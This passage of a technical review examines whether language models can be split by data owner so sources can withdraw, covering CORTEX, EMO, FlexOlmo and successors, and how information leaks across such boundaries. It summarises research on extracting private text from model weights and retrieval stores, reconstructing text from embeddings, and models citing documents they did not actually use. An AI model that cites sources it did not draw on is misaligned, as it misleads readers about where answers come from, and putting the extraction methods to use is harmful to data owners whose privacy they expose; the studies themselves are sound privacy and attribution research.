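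The modules are selective, but removing one takes away only a small part of what the model can do in that domain. On real text, Qwen3-8B trained with CORTEX had an average loss of 1.730. Removing a domain's module raised the loss in that domain by an average of 0.156, which gives 1.886. The same model had a loss of 1.868 after ordinary training on the six domains. So without its law module, the CORTEX model would predict court decisions roughly as well as an ordinary model that had trained on them. In the small model, removing a module raises the loss from 0.07 to about 0.26, whereas guessing a digit at random would give 2.3.

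CORTEX started from pretrained Qwen3 models and trained them for another 5,000 updates of 48 samples each, so it mostly divided up weights that already held knowledge of law and medicine. The shared module and the weights that CORTEX leaves unassigned also keep learning from every domain. The experiments did not include a comparison with a filtered model or an attempt to restore a removed domain by fine-tuning.

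As with GRAM, average loss is a poor guide to whether a particular fact is gone, and Meng, Tang and Wong didn't test individual facts.

Using CORTEX for publishers would be harder still. The method needs a domain label for every training example, and Meng, Tang and Wong expect it to work less well when domains overlap or labels are noisy. GRAM's modules could absorb related text that had no label, but nobody has tested this for CORTEX. With six domains, CORTEX already makes each training step 18–24% slower and needs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much memory. Step 2 would compare nearly 500,000 pairs of gradients for every group if there were 1,000 publishers.

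The rule would also treat a widely copied news exclusive as common knowledge, because the copies' gradients agree.

### Do experts specialise by themselves?

Some mixture-of-experts models seem to have the boundary built in. Besides routed experts, which a router selects, they have one or more shared experts that process every token. If training put common knowledge in the shared experts and specific knowledge in the routed ones, nobody would have to specify the boundary.

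*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this division. Shared experts handled general tasks such as recognising names, and routed experts handled more specific ones such as geographical attributes. Blocking the top ten experts lowered a measure of accuracy on geographical questions by 76% in OLMoE, which has no shared experts, but by only 43% in a Qwen model that has them. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the shared experts, which can make up for missing routed ones. This makes the model more robust, but also suggests that the shared experts store some geographical knowledge.

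In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much less specialisation. For each of nine domains, such as mathematics, law and biology, they listed the routed experts that each of three models used most. When they compared two domains' lists, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one averaged 0.87. For lists of eight, this means that the two share more than seven experts on average. The overlap was just as high in a model with two shared experts, so including shared experts did not keep common work out of the routed ones. But they recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and the overlap may be partly due to multiple-choice questions ending in similar ways.

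Both findings make more sense at the level of single neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributed to a layer's output and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Neurons that mattered for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other domains. Switching off a whole expert would therefore damage the model's performance in several domains.

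The same study found that neurons specialise by the format of a task as well as its subject. Two samples with the same kind of content shared 61–67% of their top neurons when they had the same format, but only 35% when one was multiple-choice and the other asked for free text. A boundary that emerges from ordinary training may therefore depend as much on a source's format as on its content.

This is partly because a router multiplies a token's internal vector by a table of weights, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, conclude that experts specialise only as far as the model's internal vectors already do, and that the resulting groups often make little sense to people. When different models answered the same question, the overlap in their experts was about 60%, no higher than for unrelated questions.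 *RouterInterp* (2026) likewise describes an expert's speciality as a collection of small, unrelated topics. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), experts specialise cleanly on artificial data with well-defined clusters, but specialisation on real text is hard even to measure.

### Learning from document boundaries

A small change to training can make experts specialise by subject without any subject labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use only the fact that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject. For each document, they average the router's probabilities over all its tokens and select the d experts with the highest averages:

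pool = top d experts by (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the router's probabilities for token t. Every token in the document must then choose its experts from this pool. A document about vaccines can't use one set of experts for its nouns and another for its commas, so experts that work well together on medical text tend to end up in the same pool. The value of d varies at random from one document to the next, which lets the finished model work with subsets of different sizes.

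Training normally includes a penalty that makes the router spread tokens evenly over the experts. If the penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it spreads each document's tokens across more experts, which conflicts with the pool. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore calculate it over a much larger set of documents.

They trained a model on a trillion tokens. The model has 14 billion weights and uses one billion of them for each token. It has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. When they grouped tokens by which experts processed them, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics. In a standard model, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions.

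Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered the EMO model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered a standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. Those losses are large because the full standard model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The full EMO model did about as well on MMLU (42.8%) but slightly worse on school word problems (12.0% against 13.9%) and on a set of tests that includes trivia (57.9% against 59.7%).

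These experiments show that the selected experts are nearly sufficient for a subject. Withdrawal also requires them to be necessary, meaning that the model loses the subject when an operator deletes them and keeps the rest. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts, such as those for gambling in an application for children, but leave this for future work. Switching off a group may not remove much knowledge of its subject. The pool is sometimes nearly as large as the whole set of experts, so documents about gambling also train experts outside their usual group, and every document trains the shared expert and the attention blocks.

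A document usually has one owner, so document boundaries match sources more closely than subject labels do. But EMO chooses each document's pool of experts based on its content, so the experts end up divided by topic, like the blocks in Apple's memory bank. To make the pools follow ownership, the developer would have to assign them by publisher, and then the network would no longer be learning the boundary.

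## Can parts trained by separate data owners be combined?

If a network is divided by data owner, each owner can train its own part on its own computers and keep its data there. The parts work together fairly well when every owner starts from the same frozen model. In the main demonstration, FlexOlmo from the Allen Institute for AI, eight parts together clearly outperform the public model they started from. But nobody has tested these systems on questions that need one fact from each of two owners, and the largest system has only eight parts.

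A source store can hold everything it should and still be useless to the rest of the network, because internal signals have no standard meaning. A vector that represents "virus" in one network may represent nothing in another. GRAM's modules worked well together, but one developer had trained them jointly with a shared core.

### Why separately trained networks clash

Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Suppose one network has two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same neurons in reverse order. Averaging their weights gives both neurons input weights of (0.5, 0.5), which destroys both features. *Git Re-Basin*, a merging method by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, which in this example preserves both neurons exactly.

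Reordering neurons works only if the networks have the same layout and have learned roughly the same features. OpenMined cites Git Re-Basin as evidence that independently trained models can merge without losing accuracy, but only for models trained on similar data. Networks from different owners are worth combining because the owners' data differ. If a hospital's network has a neuron for a virus and a newspaper's has one for football transfers, no reordering will make them match.

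OpenMined also cites a result from federated learning, in which several sites train copies of one model on their own data and a server averages the copies. In a 2018 experiment by Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao of the Cornell work on lookups), accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when the data differed between sites, so the share of errors nearly tripled. This result implies very little for language models, because MNIST has only ten possible answers. Federated learning also normally repeats the averaging throughout training, which keeps the copies from drifting far apart. OpenMined describes federated systems as keeping clear attribution boundaries, but the averaged model has no separate part that an owner could switch off.

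Language models can lose far more when their weights diverge before merging. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-weight model separately for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged the weights. The original model scored 31.3 across seven kinds of test. After relatively light training in each domain, the averaged model scored 36.9. When the training also included a stage on large domain-specific collections, the averaged model scored only 6.5.

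Earlier designs avoided some of this averaging. DEMix layers, which did badly in the comparison with GRAM, give each kind of text its own feed-forward blocks. Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) trains a complete model for each domain from a common starting point and combines the models' predictions when somebody uses them. Each model i gets a weight based on its loss Lᵢ on the text of the question x:

wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ(x)/τ)

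The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best model. With τ = 1 and losses of 2 and 3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model that best predicts the question's wording therefore gets the most weight, even if it can't answer the question. A later method, BTX, copies the separate models' feed-forward blocks into one mixture-of-experts model and averages their other parameters. It then trains the combined model on all the owners' data together, which the owners wanted to avoid.

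### FlexOlmo's common anchor

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need to pool data. They first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then trains a part of its own:

1. Copy the public model and add a second feed-forward block beside the original in every layer, with the same starting weights.
2. Freeze everything that came from the public model, including its attention blocks.
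3. Train only the new blocks (the "expert") and a routing vector on the owner's data, for 50 billion tokens.
4. Hand over the expert and the routing vector, but not the data.

Every expert learns to work with the same frozen layers, so experts trained separately still produce outputs those layers can use. In a test with four experts, the model averaged 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

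For a token with internal vector x, the assembled model scores each expert as rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is the expert's routing vector. It keeps the k highest-scoring experts and mixes their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Mᵢ is the expert and gᵢ is its weight, computed from the scores. An owner's routing vector starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of its documents, and training adjusts it. Assembling the router only requires stacking these vectors, so the assembly is concatenation in OpenMined's sense. To remove an owner, the operator deletes that owner's expert and routing vector.

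During training, the router compares each owner's expert only with the public one, so the mathematics expert's scores may not be comparable with the code expert's. Shi and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting a small amount from every owner's score, so that each expert is used for fewer inputs. Owners can also pick public documents that resemble their private ones, and the operator can tune the router on those.

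The full model has the public part and seven experts, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. The table gives results from the smaller experiment, which used a public part and experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The average covers eight groups of tests.

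| Model | Average | MMLU | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Equal average of weights | 39.6 | 54.7 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| BTX, joint training on public data only | 40.0 | 56.2 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| BTM | 43.4 | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 46.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
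| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beats BTM by 10% in relative terms, mostly because of mathematics. On the other seven groups, its average lead is less than one point. With all eight parts, FlexOlmo averages 52.4, compared with 47.6 for BTM and 42.4 for the public model. Its lead over BTM falls to about three points when mathematics is excluded. Shi and colleagues report a 41% gain over the public model, but the averages in their tables give about 30% with four parts and 24% with eight. About half of the gain with eight parts comes from mathematics and code, where the public model scored close to zero.

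The gain on MMLU, from 55.9 to 60.4 with eight parts, also warrants some caution because Shi and colleagues used searches based on MMLU's test questions to choose which Reddit forums to include. They then had a language model rewrite the posts as similar questions.

They also applied the method to a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens. With experts for mathematics and code, the combined model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same training compute. But the combined model needs 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

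### What happens when an owner withdraws

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores fell on news writing and hardly changed on other tasks. Their chart of these results gives no exact figures, but the full model had only a small advantage over the public model on news writing to begin with (80.7 versus 76.0). A language model judged how well written and coherent the articles were, so the scores are weak evidence of whether removing the expert also removed particular facts.

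The design is better evidence of removal, because the public part and the other experts never trained on the withdrawn collection. Deleting that collection's expert therefore leaves something close to a filtered model, apart from small effects of tuning the router. But the collections only simulate data owners. "News" contains articles from many publishers, and deleting its expert removes them all. A classifier removed news from the public web text, but any articles it missed still influence the public part after the expert is deleted.

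*DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that answers questions about images, with five experts each trained on a different dataset. Removing the expert trained on GQA lowered the GQA score from 55.4 to 43.4. The public model scored only 13.8, so the other four experts had learned most of the same skill from their own data. Removing the TextVQA expert raised the TextVQA score from 42.7 to 45.2. Under a payment scheme based on ablations, that owner's contribution to its own subject would count as negative.

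An owner that keeps its data private still shares weights trained on that data, and someone might be able to extract the text from them. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the collection, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 1.6% for a model trained only on the collection. The last figure may be the most relevant, because anyone who has the assembled model can run one expert without the others.

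Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound because the mathematics collection is, they say, the smallest, and its expert saw each document about three times. But by their token counts, the Reddit collection is half the size of the mathematics one, so 50 billion tokens of training would repeat it about five times. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

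### What later systems changed

Each full-size FlexOlmo expert adds roughly 4 billion weights. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of the experts without further training. They subtracted the public weights from each expert's weights and kept only the strongest components of the difference, which gives the same kind of thin tables as a LoRA adapter. The compressed model has 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion, and its average test score was 47.18 instead of 45.46. They chose how far to compress each expert partly by its scores on the same tests, which may explain some of the improvement. Reasoning tests needed larger experts than knowledge tests, so a store of mainly facts might be fairly small.

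Freezing every shared layer can prevent an expert from learning new behaviour. When Morrison and colleagues trained an expert to call software tools, it scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when training could also change the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. Their system, BAR, therefore lets some or all of the shared layers change in the later stages of training, then averages the owners' versions of those layers. BAR scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 scored by a single model retrained on all the data.

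BAR makes withdrawal harder because each owner's data influences the averaged layers. To remove an owner, the operator would have to delete that owner's expert, average the remaining versions of the layers again, and retrain the router, which learns from samples of every owner's data.

Other work has tried to improve routing without collecting private samples. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *MetaMoE* that the public documents FlexOlmo uses to tune its router are too similar. Their method chooses documents that resemble the owner's data but differ from each other, and trains the owner's expert on them too. They report better results than earlier methods on both images and text. They also claim that the list of chosen documents carries no private information, but that can't be quite right, since the choice depends on the owner's data. For example, if a hospital's list were mostly articles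 about one rare disease, it would reveal something about the hospital's patients.

Even with good routing, one expert can drown out another if its outputs are larger. Singha and colleagues show this by rewriting the mixture as

y = M_pub(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ · Δᵢ(x), where Δᵢ(x) = Mᵢ(x) − M_pub(x)

Suppose the router gives a hospital's expert a weight of 0.6 and a newspaper's expert 0.2. If their differences from the public expert have lengths 1 and 10, the hospital's expert shifts the output by 0.6 and the newspaper's by 2. DistMoE adds a small adapter to each expert and trains it to make these lengths similar, using only the owner's data and public data. It scored about one point higher than FlexOlmo's method on GQA with one language model, and 5.5 points higher with another on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that aren't in the picture.

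### Combining texts, predictions or activations

FlexOlmo and its successors mix internal activations, but owners can also contribute text or finished predictions. OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* outlines both alternatives but reports no measurements. In federated retrieval, each owner indexes its documents on its own server. The user chooses which owners to consult, the system sends the query only to them, and each owner's rules determine what its server may release. The language model then reads the returned passages side by side. In the other design, each owner runs its own model and the system combines their predictions, much like a vote.

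The difference matters when the answer depends on data from two owners. Suppose a user asks which town Ada Lind's company is based in. There are ten companies, each in a different town. A business register lists Lind as the head of Norvik but has no addresses. A newspaper has published all ten addresses, including Norvik's in Bergen, but has never mentioned Lind.

The register's model has no information about the towns, so it gives each one a probability of 10%. The newspaper's model can't identify the company in the question, so it also gives each town 10%. Any weighted average of the two predictions is therefore 10% for every town, even though the owners' combined data contain the answer.

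If the register's entry and the newspaper's article are both in the prompt, the model can read that Lind runs Norvik and that Norvik is in Bergen. Mixing the experts' activations could also work if the register's expert supplies "Norvik" in an early layer and the newspaper's expert uses it in a later one. But FlexOlmo trains each expert on one owner's data beside the public model, so the two experts are never trained to work together in this way. Balesni and colleagues' models often failed at questions that require combining two such facts, even when both facts were in the same weights.

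Averaging does work if the system writes out the intermediate step. The register's model gives a 100% probability that Lind runs Norvik, and the newspaper's model gives 10%. The average is 55%, compared with 5% for each other company. Once "Norvik" is in the text, the newspaper's model gives Bergen 100% and the register's model gives it 10%, so Bergen also averages 55%.

| Method | What the owners must share | Answers the Lind question in one step? | Attribution that survives |
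|---|---|---|---|
| Joining texts | A language the model can read | Yes, if it retrieves both texts | Each passage keeps its source, and the operator can remove one and ask again |
| Averaging predictions | A list of possible tokens | No | Each owner's share of a token's probability |
| Mixing activations | The same frozen model | Possibly | The effect of switching off an owner's expert |

Averaging gives exact shares, but they are easy to misread. Of the 55% probability for "Bergen", the newspaper supplied 50 points and the register 5, so a payment based on that final word would go mostly to the newspaper. But without the register, the system would never have written "Norvik" and could only have guessed the town. Attribution therefore has to cover the whole answer, which requires removing each owner's part in turn and running the question again.

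The same test works when texts are joined, and a person can also read the passages to see what each source supplied. When activations are mixed, later layers transform the sum of the experts' outputs, so there is no simple way to divide the result among the experts. The router's weights are a poor measure of each expert's contribution, as the example of the hospital and newspaper experts shows. Switching an expert off is a sound test of that owner's effect, but it requires another run for each owner.

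### From ten owners to a million

Routing errors can lower scores substantially even with only four models. Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and send it to a single expert. The mathematics score was 41.5 when OLMo 2 chose the expert and 21.5 when Llama 3.1 did. The mathematics expert alone scored 50.4, so Llama 3.1 presumably sent many of the questions to the wrong expert.

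Nobody has tried anything close to a million owners, so these figures are rough calculations. Suppose each wrong owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the right one. With ten owners, the right one comes first about 99% of the time. With a thousand, an average of one wrong owner scores higher. With a million, about a thousand do, and a model that uses four experts would almost never include the right one. Real errors would cluster among owners with similar material, and these errors might do less harm if several of those owners had the answer.

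Averaging the owners' predictions equally fails even sooner. If one of ten owners can identify Lind's company, Norvik, and the others guess evenly among ten companies, the average gives Norvik a probability of 19% and every other company 9%. With a thousand owners, the figures are 10.09% and 9.99%. PATE relies on this effect to hide what only one teacher has learned, which in this case is the correct answer.

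A million full-size experts would have about 4 quadrillion weights, and a million experts compressed as in FlexMoRE would have about 600 trillion. Comparing a token with a million routing vectors of length 4,096 in each of 32 layers takes about 131 billion multiplications, several times as many as the rest of FlexOlmo's computation takes. A faster search, such as product-key search, could reduce that number.

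Text stores remove the need for separate experts, but they still need routing. One 200-token passage from each of ten owners makes 2,000 tokens, which a model can easily process, whereas passages from a million owners would total 200 million. Users can't choose sensibly among a million sources either, so the system needs a directory of what each owner holds. Owners would also have to use the same embedding model, or their similarity scores would not be comparable.

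The directory could be a tree. With 100 branches at each of three levels, it covers a million owners and needs only 300 comparisons per search. The branches would group owners only for searching, so an owner could still withdraw alone. But each level adds a chance of error. If the choice at each level is right 95% of the time, the search reaches the right owner 86% of the time. Lind's question needs two owners, and the search finds both only 74% of the time.

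## How does information cross the boundary?

An owner can lose control of a fact even if it keeps the fact in its own store. The shared part may learn the fact from other sources that repeat or imply it, and users may extract it from the store through ordinary questions. Researchers have measured several of these routes, and have also found that models often cite documents that did not supply the answer, so an operator can't rely on citations to tell which source an answer came from.

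### Copies and wrong labels

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company will close a factory, and a blog retells the story in its own words. If the newspaper withdraws, the operator deletes its store, but the blog's version stays in the blog's store, or in the shared part if enough sites repeat the story. The same happened in NULLs, where withdrawing one Wikipedia article hardly affected facts that other articles also stated.

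Whether this counts as leakage depends on what "the newspaper's data" means. If it means the files the newspaper supplied, a filtered model would also have learned the story from the blog, so the separation worked. If it means everything derived from the newspaper's reporting, someone has to find and remove the derived versions too. Word-for-word copies are fairly easy to find, but a paraphrase or translation may share no long phrase with the original. The blog may also have heard the story from someone at the company.

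Suppose 1,000 sites carry the story, 900 of them almost word for word and 100 in paraphrase. A filter that catches 99% of the near-copies and 20% of the paraphrases leaves 9 + 80 = 89 versions in the training data.

Wrong labels send a source's own text to the shared part. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that uses a classifier to filter medical text out of ordinary training and also trains the model against such text. Medical documents that the classifier misses stay in ordinary training and are left out of the set that the model trains against, so training against that set counteracts them only if its effect generalises.

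A filtered model in that study matched an unfiltered model's loss after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Text has more effect when it is concentrated in fine-tuning than when it is scattered through a long training run, so 100,000 mislabelled tokens would not necessarily undo a filter. But even a low error rate can let through far more text. If a publisher supplied 500 million tokens and 1% lost their label, 5 million would train the shared part.

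Labelling whole documents is also too coarse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports evidence that models can learn from short stretches of text inside documents, and that removing these stretches with document labels would require discarding a lot of harmless text. Ownership labels have the same problem. A book review belongs to the reviewer but may quote a page of the novel, so labelling the whole review as the reviewer's assigns that page to the wrong owner.

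### Facts that follow from other facts

Even with every copy gone, a model may know enough to imply the missing fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets both answers can work out the third. They therefore count a fact k as removed only if

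k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what the operator removed, and R is a set of rules, such as the one that links husbands, fathers and children. Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts.

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 48 rules and 400 family relationships among 100 invented people. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage, but they either left enough related facts to deduce the target fact or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

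In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models with 27 and 31 billion weights. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still retain the fact that both are Arthur Weasley's children. The researchers' method searches for chains of facts that lead to the target fact, then removes the facts needed to break every chain with the least damage to the model's other knowledge.

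That remedy would be wrong when a source withdraws, because the supporting facts may belong to other sources. If a public register supplied the marriage and a school supplied the father's name, a filtered model would contain both facts, and a newspaper that withdraws has no claim on either. This kind of deduction can therefore happen even with perfect separation. It is still a serious problem for a hospital that wants to keep something secret, because the hospital can't control what others publish.

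In these examples, someone asks for the supporting facts and draws the conclusion. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can also draw a conclusion during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but this fact wasn't in any training example. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby city.

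After about 5,000 examples per hidden city, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked what people eat there, they gave the correct dish a 57% probability, even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning. This suggests that the models inferred the cities during training.

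Another task from Treutlein and colleagues shows that a model can learn from examples that each reveal very little. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 on examples that each contained a single flip. For 22 of the copies, they could tell from the probabilities the model stated which coin it had learned.

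These results seem to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models often fail to combine two facts from separate documents. The difference is probably that treating City 50337 as Paris helps the model predict thousands of distances during training, whereas it can learn who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born without connecting the two facts. A secret that affects many records in other sources may therefore be more likely to leak than one that follows from two isolated statements.

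The experiments used narrow, purpose-built datasets, and performance was unreliable on more complex patterns. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to be able to piece together complex dangerous knowledge in this way. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

Other studies have found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models that had learned to pick risky options could also describe themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from sources that other training data show to be reliable. The shared part can therefore learn how trustworthy a source is, even if no document mentions it.

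### What users can extract from a store

Moving private facts into a store keeps them out of the shared part, but the system still has to use them in its answers. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured how much outsiders could recover from kNN-LM, the system that mixes a model's predictions with those of similar stored passages. (This is Yangsibo Huang of Princeton, not the Huang of the study on reciting text.)

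The experiment used about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as private data and GPT-2 as the public model. The simulated attacker could only request completions and perplexities. The table shows how many phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses the attack recovered, and how many of its 5,000 best attempts to recover whole texts closely resembled a real email.

| System | Perplexity on emails | Identifiers recovered | Good reconstructions |
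|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with the emails in a store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with the store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store leaks more than private fine-tuning. In their results, the store leaked more identifiers, though only by 35 to 28, and slightly fewer whole emails. The store also made the system better at predicting emails, so some of the extra leakage may result from making the system more useful. The results show that leaving the weights untouched does not by itself protect private data.

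A store can leak more than a dense model because it keeps exact text. A model may not memorise a phone number that appears once in its training data, but a store can leak the number from a single entry. The search also finds the relevant entry for whoever asks.

Suppose a dense model hasn't memorised a seven-digit number and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1. The chance of producing the whole number is 1 in 10 million. Then suppose a store supplies the right digit with certainty and has a weight λ of 0.3 in the mixture. Each correct digit now has a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance of producing the whole number rises to about 1 in 1,000. If the system always picks the most likely digit, it will produce the whole number.

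The researchers deleted the identifiers from the store before using it. When they also removed them from the fine-tuning data, the attack recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83. When they cleaned only the store and processed queries with a model fine-tuned on the original emails, the attack still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, which must have come from the model's weights.

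This remedy depends on recognising what is private. Software can find phone numbers by their format, but it can't easily recognise a sentence that reveals a planned merger. For such secrets, Huang and colleagues tried mixing public text into the store and the training data, which helped only modestly. FlexOlmo's extraction test also recovered some text from weights trained on one owner's data.

### Text from stored vectors

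Some systems let an owner share embeddings, the vectors used for searching, instead of the text. This protects the text less than it appears to. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Vec2Text to turn embeddings of passages up to 128 tokens long back into text. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), some earlier work had recovered only an unordered collection of words, while Vec2Text reconstructs the text and corrects it over several steps.

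Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, with 800 samples in each of five categories. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. It did worse on computer code.

The samples were only 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. Longer passages are probably harder to reproduce exactly, but one recovered sentence can be enough to identify a patient's illness. Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each kind of embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that avoids this requirement and recovers the key meaning of a text from any embedding.

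An index of embeddings therefore needs roughly the same protection as the documents. This affects the directory that a system with a million owners would need. An average of the embeddings of a thousand documents, like the one FlexOlmo uses to initialize its routing vectors, should reveal much less about any single document than that document's own embedding.

### Many harmless answers can reveal a secret

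A permission check usually considers one query at a time, but what a user learns depends on all the answers together. Suppose a secret manufacturing process has 20 settings with two options each, which gives 1,048,576 possible processes. The company allows questions that reveal one setting, because one answer alone still leaves 524,288 possibilities. But a user who asks about all 20 settings learns the entire process, even though the check worked as designed every time.

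The company could keep a history for each user, but several users can pool their answers. The answers can also come from different owners. In the earlier example, a register lists Ada Lind as the head of Norvik and a newspaper places Norvik in Bergen. Each owner may be willing to reveal its own fact, and neither would know that a user had obtained both. If the combination is sensitive, someone has to check what users have obtained across all owners, which requires a record of what everyone asked.

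### Citing a document the model did not use

Many retrieval systems prompt the model to cite its sources as it writes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

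Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from Command R+'s answers, added them to other documents and asked the model the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated search, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The 55% is hard to interpret without a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a model will usually cite a document again if it already cited it, with or without an added phrase. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and subtracted the citation rate without the added words. For relevant but uncited documents, 9.1% to 14.8% of citations followed the added words on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% did on a web dataset. The model never cited these documents for the same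 claim without the added words, so subtracting that rate explains none of the drop from 57%, which probably comes from other differences between the studies, such as the model and the scoring.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Three search agents built on the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

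van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They copied internal vectors between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document to see which ones made the model cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, and seemed to run partly in parallel with producing the answer. They studied short questions with one sentence pattern, so other models and longer answers may work differently.

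When a model follows a planted phrase, we learn that its citation is unreliable, but not where its answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asking again. If the model repeated the original fact, it must have used its memory. Of the six models tested, Llama-3.1-8B did this for 15.7% of claims. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% at half a billion weights to 13.3% at 14 billion.

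In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89–100% of the claims made from memory still had a citation. A common automatic check uses another model to test whether the passages support a claim. It did no better than chance at spotting the claims made from memory, even though the cited passages now gave a different date.

The rate depends on how believable the false date is. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. With unaltered documents, memory and the passage usually agree, so this test can't show which one the model used.

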